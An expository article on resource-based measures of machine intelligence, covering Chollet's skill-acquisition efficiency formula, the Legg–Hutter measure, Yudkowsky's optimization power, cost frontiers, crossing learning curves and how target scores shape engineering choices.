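# Measuring intelligence by the resources it uses, and what target scores do to engineering

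## What does it mean to measure intelligence by the resources it uses?

Resource-based measures of intelligence rate a system by the resources it uses to reach a level of skill, not just by the level itself. These resources may be examples studied, electricity, computing time, money or moves in a game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from given prior knowledge and experience. Other researchers measure energy or price instead. Many of these measures depend on a target score, and engineers who know the target can build for it, so the subject also includes how such targets affect engineering.

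Most testing in artificial intelligence (AI) relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs or environments with known desired outcomes and a rule for scoring responses. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because every team faces the same test and can repeat it cheaply. But he objects that a score on a known task doesn't show how the system acquired its skill. Developers can "buy" skill with hand-written knowledge or more training data. His example is a lookup table that answers each new situation with the response stored for the most similar old one. Given unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game but would be able to handle almost nothing else.

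Current results include many cases where AI systems score the same but differ in how much money or time they use. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested computer-use agents, AI programs that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. On 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 91.6% and took about the same time, but Gemini cost 11 cents per task and Astra 71 cents. In the same tests, Kimi K3 matched Astra at another setting but took 4.4 times as long. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tie on CORE-Bench v1.1, where agents must reproduce published findings from the original code. Two OpenAI models each scored 97.4%, and one cost roughly 60% less than the other. With only 39 tasks, the test can't rule out a difference in accuracy between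 them (the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.8% to 99.5%), but a cost gap of that size is still informative.

### Kinds of resource

A resource here is anything a system uses up in learning or performing a task. Built-in knowledge, such as a chess program's opening book, also counts because it replaces learning the system would otherwise have to do, even though it isn't used up.

| Resource | Spent in building the system | Spent each time it runs |
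|---|---|---|
| Examples | Training data, practice games | Examples supplied with the task |
| Built-in knowledge | Rules and features that designers write in | Usually nothing further |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations in training | Operations, or words and word-pieces processed, per answer |
| Energy | Electricity for training | Electricity per answer |
| Time | Hours or months of training | Seconds or minutes per task |
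| Money | Hardware, staff, data | Price per task |
| Actions | Moves made in practice | Moves made during the test |

*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) includes software, hardware, network facilities and human work such as labelling data among the resources to count. Chollet's formula counts only prior knowledge and experience. He mentions that other researchers might add computation, time, energy and risk, the last because gathering experience can be dangerous for an animal or a robot. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, names the same two resources as he does in its *ARC-AGI Series*. In practice, it has published an efficiency figure with every result since the second version of the benchmark, starting with cost because that is the quantity most directly comparable between people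 and machines.

Even a single resource can be measured in different units. *Green AI* (2019) recommends measuring computation in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a program, because elapsed time depends on the hardware and on whatever else is running on it. But a program with few operations may still be slow if it must perform them one after another. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared designs for language models and found that their ranking reversed when the unit changed. A design that reuses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in many layers looks efficient by number of parameters but inefficient by number of operations.

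The two right-hand columns of the table need separate accounts. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish a system cost, which the developer incurs once, from an application cost, which recurs with each user or use. If the system cost is *C* and the application costs are *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, the total is *C* + *C*₁ + … + *C*ₙ, and the average cost per application approaches the average application cost as *n* grows. Developers of early speech recognisers trained a system once, and each user then spent hours adapting it to one voice. Later systems did not need this adaptation, so the application cost fell.

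Whether to count the resources used to build a system depends on the purpose of the comparison. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that running models accounts for 80–90% of machine-learning work, which is the usual argument for ignoring training. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) argues instead that the resources counted for a large pre-trained model should include all the energy of its pre-training. A customer choosing between two services can reasonably ignore that energy, but someone who wants to know how efficiently a system learned has to count it, because the learning happened during pre-training.

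A resource is unmetered if it improves the score but the measure does not count it. For example, price per task does not count training data, and a count of moves does not count the computation between moves. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues checked what researchers had disclosed about five DeepMind board-game systems and 20 systems that play Atari video games. Hardware mattered for all 25 systems, but the papers did not mention it for any of them. The comparisons of computer-use agents and CORE-Bench agents above record price but leave training data and training computation unmetered.

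A measure that counts only some resources can mislead, because one resource can often replace another. A developer can halve the number of examples a system needs by building in more knowledge, or reduce the number of moves it makes by having it compute for longer before each one. The measured efficiency then improves, but total resource use may not fall.

### Four forms of measure

Let *S*(*r*) be the score a system has reached after using an amount *r* of some resource. The common measures of efficiency are different ways of reading the curve of *S*(*r*) against *r*. When the resource is training examples and the score comes from unseen cases, researchers call this a learning curve.

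The simplest measure is the score divided by the resource, *S*(*r*)/*r*, in units such as points per dollar or correct answers per joule. Such a ratio needs a stated boundary. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) compares the human brain's power use, about 20 watts, with the megawatt-hours used by large training runs, but accepts energy comparisons only where the tester has said what the system includes and which energy uses count. The ratio also describes a program and its computer together, because less efficient hardware needs more energy for the same measured intelligence, as *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) points out.

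Ratios of score to cost also favor cheap, weak systems. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% at about one cent per task, or about 6,000 points per dollar. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at 11 cents per task, or about 830 points per dollar. Luna's ratio is about seven times higher, but its score is too low for anyone who needs 90%.

A cost-to-level measure avoids this by fixing a target level *θ* in advance and recording the smallest *r* at which *S*(*r*) ≥ *θ*. A system that never reaches *θ* has no result. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used this kind of measure in 1885, when he published counts of the repetitions a person needs to memorise lists of meaningless syllables perfectly. Perfect recall is the target level, and repetitions are the resource. In machine learning, the MLPerf benchmark similarly measures the time it takes to train a given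 model to a given quality.

A fixed-budget measure does the reverse. The tester sets the amount *b* that each system may spend and records its score, *S*(*b*), as in a school exam with a time limit. Every system gets a result, including weak ones.

The cost frontier requires no preset score or budget. *InclusionMed* (2026) places a medical AI model on the frontier if no tested alternative offers a higher score at the same or lower cost, or the same score at a lower cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), on average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier, and the most expensive run was on it in only one of nine benchmarks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) prefers the frontier to a ranking by score per dollar because the frontier shows both score and cost. Buyers, rather than testers, can then set a minimum accuracy or maximum cost and choose the best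 system that meets it.

Which systems are on the frontier still depends on what the axes measure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when resource use was measured in tokens (the word-pieces that a language model processes), but in only one when it was measured in dollars. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted DeepMind's Go programs by playing strength, computation and reliance on human play, and AlphaZero fell short of the frontier. AlphaZero was still an important advance because it also mastered chess and shogi, but the chart had no axis for generality.

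### When learning curves cross

These choices can change which system ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, system A reaches 80% after 100 training examples and levels off at 85%, while system B needs 300 examples to reach 80% but continues improving and reaches 95% after 1,000. A ranks higher if the target is 80%, because it needs a third as many examples, but only B can reach a target of 90%.

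Now suppose that A uses 50 watt-hours of energy per example and B uses 10. A uses 5,000 watt-hours to reach 80% and B uses 3,000, so B now wins at the target where A had won before.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for 80% | 100 | 300 | A |
| Examples needed for 90% | never reached | between 300 and 1,000 | B |
| Score after 100 examples | 80% | below 80% | A |
| Score after 1,000 examples | 85% | 95% | B |
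| Energy needed for 80% | 5,000 Wh | 3,000 Wh | B |

Each system is the same in every row. If the frontier is drawn by number of examples, A's result at 100 examples and B's at 1,000 are both on it, which fairly describes two systems that are good at different things. If the frontier is drawn by energy, A's 80% result is not on it, because B gets the same score with less energy.

Real learning curves cross often enough for this to matter. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed in 15 of them, with logistic regression, the simpler method, ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. Another pair of methods crossed in 7 of 15 datasets. A few papers claim that learning curves do not cross, but at least one may have used datasets too small to reach the crossing point.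 Neural networks' curves can cross too. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), the image classifier DenseNet121 beats MobileNetV2 at a training size of 24 and loses to it at 240, both times by a significant margin.

Averaging over the whole learning curve does not help, because, as Viering and Loog note, the area under the curve, a popular summary, cannot distinguish a method that improves quickly at first from one that performs well at the end. The risk of picking the wrong method is greatest when somebody has to choose early. Successive halving, for example, gives many candidate methods a small budget, discards the worst and gives the rest more. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes a test of this procedure on two groups of methods. It almost always picked the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less reliably in the group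 whose curves often crossed.

### Why the target level matters

A and B can be the same design trained with different settings. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce training runs of a single image-recognition network under different values of weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's parameters small. With a lower value, the network improved faster at first but ended with a worse result. They conclude that in MLPerf, a method that reaches some quality *X* twice as fast as its rival may be slower to reach a quality slightly above *X*, or may never reach it. An engineer can therefore produce something like system A on purpose, which is sensible if the target is 80% and there is a prize for using few examples.

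Measuring intelligence by the resources needed to reach a certain level requires a target level, which gives engineers a reason to skip improvements beyond it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that testers say it measures. The 80% target in the example might have good construct validity as a measure of quick early learning but very little as a measure of how capable a system can become.

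The same pressure affects the rest of the engineering. Nadgir and colleagues describe how developers working against a fixed benchmark adjust prompts, time limits and recovery rules in response to failures on it, so a high score may partly reflect adaptation to that test. The engineers' effort is also a resource, and a contest with a published target gives them a strong reason to use it, but neither the price per task nor the number of examples includes it.

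## Can intelligence be defined as results divided by resources?

Defining intelligence as results divided by resources requires one number for each. Several theorists have worked out the number for results in detail. Resources are harder to reduce to one number because a system uses computation, data and time, which have no common unit. Even when only one resource matters and is easy to count, the ratio can rank systems in an order few people would accept.

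### The Legg–Hutter measure

One influential definition counts results and leaves computation out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Their formula is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

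- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its universal intelligence.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves with each extra bit in the environment's program. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one-thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one-millionth. A narrow system therefore scores badly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, for example, does very well in one complex environment but poorly in the rest. By Legg and Hutter's reasoning, it ranks below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

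*V* depends only on the rewards an agent earns, not on how much computation it uses. An agent can calculate for a second or a million years between two actions and get the same score. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Before each action, it considers every environment it might be in and every possible future.

The formula does reflect experience. In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−*k*) in cycle *k* whenever its action differs from its previous one. The reward available in each cycle equals the total available in all later cycles, so an agent that notices the pattern one cycle late loses half the reward that was left.

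Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computation out of their definition of intelligence. They consider a resource limit either superfluous or wrong. If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems like a human. A ratio of results to brain size would rate the rat far above a human, but nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

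The rat example is a good argument against dividing results by resources, but it does not address brute force. Legg and Hutter accept that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions. Their formula penalises an agent for trying those solutions in the environment, because it loses reward in the meantime, but not for trying them in its own calculations. They treat the amount of computation as a separate matter, and describe achieving the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal for AI algorithms. For them, intelligence is measured by results alone, and dividing it by resources measures how good an algorithm is.

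### Putting the cost into the problem

Other researchers want resource limits in the definition itself. In a 1995 definition that Legg and Hutter quote, Pei Wang calls intelligence the ability of an information-processing agent "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, an agent with all the knowledge and computing power it needs cannot show intelligence, however well it performs. AIXI, which has unlimited computation, would not qualify. But the definition gives no quantity to calculate, so it cannot be used to rank two agents that both have insufficient knowledge and resources.

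A more mathematical approach changes the weights in the Legg–Hutter formula. The formula needs new weights anyway, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. For that reason, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed the speed prior, a set of starting probabilities that depend on a program's running time as well as its length. Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, suggests using the speed prior's measure of complexity, Levin complexity, in the Legg–Hutter formula. Levin complexity is roughly the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time.

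Suppose one environment has a 20-bit program that runs for about a billion steps (2^30), and another has a 35-bit program that runs for about a thousand (2^10). By length alone, the first is simpler and gets 32,768 times the weight. If running time is included, the first has a complexity of 20 + 30 = 50 and the second 35 + 10 = 45, so the second gets 32 times the weight. Hibbard leaves this idea for future work, but Levin complexity has been useful in practice. José Hernández-Orallo used it to grade letter puzzles in the C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe. The series "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has 12.

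This change gives slow environments less weight, but it still leaves out the agent's own computation. An agent that thinks for a million years before each action would keep all of its reward.

Hibbard's own measure also builds resource use into the problem. The agent plays a guessing game in which it must predict the next binary digit from an environment with at most *m* internal states. Its level is the largest *m* for which it eventually stops making mistakes in every such environment, and *t* is the number of steps it takes to reach that point. The pair (*m*, *t*) therefore measures the agent's level against the experience it needed, but doesn't count computation. Hibbard proves that for any given level, some agent can reach it. The agent in his proof simulates every environment in the set at once and crosses out each one that makes a wrong prediction. For environments with ten states,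 that means simulating about 10^26 possible rule tables. Hibbard accepts that more computing resources bring a higher level. He calls a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to adjust for them interesting, but still sees a use for a measure of success that ignores how much computation the agent used.

Hernández-Orallo later proposed a measure of generality based on the difficulty of tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, starts from the observation that an agent with limited resources cannot succeed at everything, so it makes little sense to require success at every task. He asks instead whether the agent can do all the tasks up to some difficulty, which a tester can define as the minimum resources needed to solve a task. Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Then:

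- capability is the area under the curve of *ψ*(*h*), or Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*
- spread is √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*
- generality is 1 divided by the spread.

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it has a capability of 5. Its *M* is 12.5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. Its capability is also 5, but its *M* is 25 and its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2. Generality therefore distinguishes the reliable agent from the patchy one. But the horizontal axis shows the minimum resources each task requires, so an agent that uses a thousand times that minimum gets the same capability and generality as one that solves the same tasks without waste.

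### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed counting what the agent itself spends. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, objects to a suggestion he once heard from a senior AI researcher, that memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth could measure a system's intelligence. Those are costs, he argues, and belong on the other side of the ledger. His calculation has these steps:

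1. List the possible outcomes, or put a measure on them if there are too many to count.
2. Rank them by the agent's preferences.
3. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved.
4. Divide that count by the total number of outcomes, which gives the chance that a random choice would do as well.
5. Take the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that chance. The answer is the agent's optimization power in bits.
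6. Divide by the resources used.

An agent with 20 bits of optimization power can hit a one-in-a-million target. The sixth step separates intelligence from power. When Yudkowsky set out the first five steps again in *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson, an economist who had also worked in AI, asked how this measure differed from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate raw bits with intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimization across many domains. His standard example is evolution. It has produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build, but he calls it stupid by human standards because it used vastly more time and material than engineers do.

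Suppose a van leaves a depot to make ten deliveries. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and shorter routes are better. The table compares three ways to choose a route, using the number of routes examined as the resource.

| Method | Orders at least as good | Optimization power | Routes examined | Bits per route examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a random route (typical result) | 1,814,400 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
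| Use a good rule of thumb | 7 | 19.0 bits | 1,000 | 0.019 |
| Check every route | 1 | 21.8 bits | 3,628,800 | 0.000006 |

If we don't divide by resources, checking every route scores highest. A commenter on *Optimization* made this point about any measure that ignores time, resources and the number of attempts. Dividing by resources correctly puts the rule of thumb ahead of exhaustive search, by a factor of about 3,000, but it also puts the random choice ahead of the rule of thumb, by a factor of more than 50. Bits per route, like points per dollar, favors the weakest method because the first bit of optimization takes very few resources and each later bit takes more. With blind guessing, each extra bit requires about twice as many guesses.

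Bits also don't measure how much better an outcome is. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better, and argues that we need not fear such an AI.

### The exchange with Hanson

Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". He recommended the economist's production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs and features. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky conceded much of the criticism.

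Yudkowsky supplied one of the best counterexamples himself. One mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion floating-point operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, so they have the same ratio, but he thought the 80-bit mind was probably much better designed. Because bits are logarithmic, the difference can be very large. If one guess takes one operation, blind guessing reaches 40 bits in about 1.1 trillion operations, so the 40-bit mind may be no better than chance. Blind guessing would need about 10^24 operations to reach 80 bits, roughly a trillion times as many, while the second mind needs only two trillion.

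Hanson's production function avoids this problem because it does not assume that output grows in proportion to input. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* uses a standard example, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which output depends on *S*^*α* × *H*^*β*. Here *S* is software quality, *H* is the amount of hardware, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how much each contributes. If both exponents are 0.5, a system with *S* = 4 and *H* = 100 has an output of 20, and so does one with *S* = 25 and *H* = 16. Comparing them does not require adding software to hardware. If both exponents are 0.25, doubling both inputs raises output by only 41%. The ratio of output to input would then fall by 29%, even though the design is the same and only larger.

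Hanson also pointed to partial derivatives, which measure how much output changes when one input increases slightly. Yudkowsky asked whether this was any less naive, since it still divides output by resources, only in smaller amounts. His criticism is only partly fair, because a partial derivative changes one input at a time and so doesn't require totaling the inputs. But it measures only the effect of adding to an input, and it doesn't rank two systems that start with different inputs.

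Another objection concerned the numerator. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby described a program that must output 10 million bits, with every bit the same as its neighbours. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so the program's optimization power is 9,999,999 bits, although it takes only a few lines of code. If the bits instead had to form a pleasant song as an MP3 file, the task would be much harder, but the score would be lower because far more strings would qualify.

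Dividing by resources makes this worse. If the program needs one operation for each digit it writes, it scores about one bit per operation, or 25 billion times the rate of the minds in Yudkowsky's comparison. Yudkowsky answered that the task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. For somebody who could only submit random strings and hear yes or no, the string of identical digits would be harder to find than the song. He therefore distinguished optimization from impressiveness, which depends on how hard it is to find a program that solves the problem. This defends the bit count as a measure of rarity, but it also means the count does not measure how much thinking a problem requires. Another commenter added that the string becomes easier to find than the song if the tester gives partial credit, because a program can then improve the string one digit at a time. The difficulty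 therefore depends on the searcher's feedback, which the bit count does not include.

### Resources that cannot be added together

Yudkowsky's example of the two minds involves only one resource, floating-point operations. Dividing by several resources requires adding them together, which requires an exchange rate between them. Division works for fungible resources, whose units are interchangeable, such as processor cycles or computer memory. Information is mostly not fungible. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and if a writer draws on a thousand unique memories to write an essay, nobody can say how much resource the essay used.

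Economists normally use market prices to combine different resources. Price per task, as in the comparisons of computer-use agents, puts electricity, hardware and time on one scale. Yudkowsky objects that prices depend on the judgement of the people who trade, so they are unreliable in a society with foolish investors. Prices also can't be used to measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because that economy sets them. These flaws matter less to somebody choosing between two services, but price can't be part of a definition of intelligence, because a system would then become more intelligent whenever electricity became cheaper.

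The exchange rate might instead come from the system's own choices. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that a well-run AI should balance its resources until it gains nothing by moving a unit from one task to another. Its choices would then show what each resource is worth to it. Yudkowsky replied that an outside observer could not infer the exchange rate this way. If an AI treats one unit of memory as worth two of processing, memory may really be twice as valuable, or the AI may use its processor half as well as it should. The observer would need to know how intelligent the AI was before working out the exchange rate.

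A commenter raised the more basic objection that something is a resource only if an agent could have used it for another goal. An agent pursuing its ultimate goal has nothing else to save resources for, so it has no reason to care about efficiency. Results per unit of resource would then be a sensible measure only of work on intermediate goals.

### What a partial ordering still allows

Yudkowsky ended by calling his division "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He wrote that he might have to be content with a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. One system ranks above another if it does at least as well with no more of any resource, and is strictly better in at least one respect. In this example, examples studied are a second resource:

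| System | Result | Operations | Examples studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40 bits | 1 trillion | 5,000 |
| X | 40 bits | 2 trillion | 5,000 |
| Y | 80 bits | 2 trillion | 5,000 |
| Z | 80 bits | 1 trillion | 50,000 |

W and Y both rank above X, W because it gets the same result with fewer operations and Y because it gets a better result from the same resources. The other four pairs have no order. The two rankings are enough to reject X, whatever operations and examples cost. W, Y and Z form the cost frontier.

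A partial ordering also uses only the rank of each result. 80 bits has to be better than 40, but not twice as good, so percentages or sales figures would work just as well if they ranked the outcomes in the same order. People also have fewer exchange rates to agree on. A buyer who needs 80 bits can rule out W and then has to decide only whether a trillion operations cost more than 45,000 examples.

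Further testing can rank some of the unranked pairs. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* noted that nobody knows what the 40-bit and 80-bit minds would achieve with each other's resources. If the 40-bit mind received two trillion operations and still reached only 41 bits, the 80-bit mind would be ahead at that number of operations. Yudkowsky also compares results at equal resources, without dividing, when he claims that human engineers would far surpass evolution if they had its 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments.

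This cautious rule leaves most pairs of systems unranked when the list of resources is long. Suppose two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each criterion, independently of the other criteria. With a score and one resource, one system is ahead on both criteria in half of comparisons. With a score and seven resources, one system is ahead on all eight in only 1 of 128 comparisons. A tester can rank more pairs by dropping resources from the list, but those resources are then no longer counted, and the extra rankings may be wrong.

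## What is skill-acquisition efficiency, and how is it calculated?

Skill-acquisition efficiency, Chollet's definition of intelligence, relates the new skill a system gains to its prior knowledge and experience. His formula measures both knowledge and experience as amounts of information about how to solve a task, so the two can be added.

### How developers buy skill

Chollet points out that a person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that also help with other things, whereas a chess program may owe its skill to its programmers. In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning, and many researchers thought it required the full range of rational thought. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without these general abilities. Its developers learned how to build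 a chess program but little about human thought, and what they built was of no use beyond similar board games.

Engineers can give a program skill by writing knowledge into it. If an engineer solves an IQ-test problem and turns the solution into code, Chollet credits the engineer with the intelligence. He compares the code to the ink and paper of a written proof.

Developers can also increase a program's skill by training it on more data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, though it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

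Adding knowledge or training data is a legitimate way to raise a skill score if the goal is only a program that plays chess or Dota 2, and Chollet accepts the score as the right measure in that case. But the score is poor evidence of general ability, because a developer can raise it this way without improving the system's ability to handle unfamiliar situations. To measure that ability, a tester has to know what knowledge the system started with, what training it received and how much the test differs from that training.

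### The parts of the definition

Chollet separates the intelligent system from the skill program it produces. For a neural network that plays a game, the training procedure is the system and the finished network is the skill program. His other terms are:

- A task is a set of programs that produce situations, score each response and return feedback. Chess is a task, and a position on the board is a situation.
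- A curriculum is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that a system goes through while training on a task.
- Skill is the total score a skill program gets in a test, averaged over all possible versions of the test.
- The skill threshold, *θ*, is the level at which a skill program counts as solving the task. Whoever uses the measure chooses it.
- A scope is the set of tasks that the system can learn to solve and that have some value to whoever uses the measure.

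At each training step, the system writes a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the system uses the feedback to update itself. When training ends, the final program takes the test. It can remember earlier situations in the test, but the system can no longer rewrite the program.

Chollet measures information with algorithmic complexity, another name for the Kolmogorov complexity in the Legg–Hutter measure. *H*(*s*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *s*. *H*(*s* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when given *x* as input, so it is small if *x* contains most of *s*.

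Let *Sol* be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the test, *Train* the shortest one that gets the best possible score in training, and *IS*₀ the system before training. Then:

- generalization difficulty is *GD* = *H*(*Sol* | *Train*, *IS*₀) / *H*(*Sol*)
- priors are *P* = (*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | *IS*₀)) / *H*(*Sol*)
- experience is *E* = Σ (*H*(*Sol* | *IS*ₜ) − *H*(*Sol* | *IS*ₜ, *data*ₜ)) / *H*(*Sol*), summed over every training step *t*.

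Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is missing from the initial system and the best training program combined. Chollet describes it as the share they explain, but his formula gives the missing share, which fits his statement that the difficulty is zero when the training program already passes the test.

He illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest programs that fits both points labels every number above zero "true". This program fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also "true". A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test right, but it takes more code. The shorter program left out information that wasn't needed to fit the training points but was needed for the test.

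Priors (*P*) are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to *P*, however much of it the system has.

Experience measures how much the system could learn about the solution from each new piece of data if it made perfect use of it. Repeated information counts again only if the system failed to absorb it earlier. If a fast learner needs only the first 10 steps of a curriculum and a slow learner needs all 100, the last 90 steps add only to the slow learner's experience. Because missed information can count more than once, *E* can exceed 1, while *P* and *GD* always lie between 0 and 1.

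### The formula

For a chosen skill threshold, Chollet defines the intelligence of a system *IS* as:

*I*(*IS*, scope) = Avg [ *ω*(*T*) × *θ*(*T*) × Σ [ *P*(*C*) × *GD*(*IS*, *T*, *C*) / (*P*(*IS*, *T*) + *E*(*IS*, *T*, *C*)) ] ]

The average covers every task *T* in the scope. The sum covers every curriculum *C* that brings the system to the threshold.

- *ω*(*T*) is the value of reaching the threshold on task *T*, and *θ*(*T*) is the threshold.
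- *P*(*C*) is the probability of curriculum *C*. Chollet uses the letter *P* for both probability and priors.
- *GD*(*IS*, *T*, *C*) is the generalization difficulty.
- *P*(*IS*, *T*) + *E*(*IS*, *T*, *C*) is priors plus experience, or all the relevant information the system has had about the task.

The central fraction in the formula divides the difficulty of the generalization by the information the system had to work with. The sum leaves out curricula that end below the threshold, so a system that learns the task only half the time gets half the credit.

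Chollet gives a second version for the best skill a system can reach. It replaces *θ*(*T*) with Θ, the system's own maximum on the task, and counts only the curricula that lead there. The value *ω* and the other quantities then also refer to that level. He finds the threshold version more useful in most cases, because people usually want good enough performance for few resources. He also argues that comparing the efficiency of systems that end at very different levels of skill makes little sense, so they should be compared at one threshold that all of them can reach. The threshold version is therefore a kind of measure of how much information a system needs to reach a set level of skill.

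### A worked example

In this invented case, the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B each contain 200 of those bits before training. The best training program supplies another 300, which leaves 500 of the 1,000 missing, so *GD* is 0.5. Both systems always reach the threshold, and *ω* × *θ* is 1. A needs 300 bits of experience and B needs 900, because B fails to absorb much of what it receives and needs it repeated.

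| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A with 400 more bits of the solution built in | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| A trained on every situation in the test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

B has three times A's experience, but its score is 45% of A's rather than a third because the denominator also includes their priors, which are equal. If neither had priors, B's score would be exactly a third of A's.

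The last two rows show how the score changes when a developer supplies skill through hard-coded knowledge or training data. In the third row, the developer hard-codes 400 of the 500 bits that training doesn't supply. This raises the priors and lowers the generalization difficulty, so the score falls by almost 90% although the skill is the same. In the fourth row, the training data covers the whole test, so the system has nothing left to generalize and its score is zero.

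The version for the best achievable skill can reverse the order of A and B. Suppose the threshold is 50 points. A can never exceed it, but B can reach 100 with more practice. If 100 points are worth enough to raise *ω* × Θ from 1 to 3, and B's fraction falls to 0.4 at that level, B scores 1.2 and A still scores 1.0.

### Computation and other missing resources

The scores for A and B don't include how much computation each system uses. A could test a billion candidate programs after each example and B only ten. *H* measures a program's length, not its running time, and *E* measures what the system could learn from the data, not the computation needed to learn it. A system can therefore use any amount of computation per example and still count as efficient. Extra computation can even raise its score, because *E* falls if the system can learn from one example what it would otherwise have needed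 three to learn.

Chollet acknowledges that his formula leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, and suggests that they could be added as a penalty. He distinguishes the computation used by the skill program, which matters when each answer takes a lot of computation, from that used by the system that produces the program. In 2019, he considered information the most useful resource to study, and noted that using less of it often reduces energy use and risk too. An animal that learns from fewer attempts uses less energy and faces less danger. But when a computer learns from fewer examples by computing longer on each one, the number of examples is a poor guide to its energy use.

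Even unlimited computation does not guarantee a high score. An exhaustive search for the shortest program that fits the training data would find *Train*, which fails the test whenever the generalization difficulty is above zero. The system also needs a good way to choose among the programs that fit.

### Can anyone calculate it?

Algorithmic complexity depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Chollet relies on a standard result that changing the language changes *H* by no more than a fixed constant. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that this constant can be arbitrarily large and doesn't cancel out of a ratio. If *GD* is 1/100 in one language and another language adds a million bits to both the numerator and the denominator, *GD* becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

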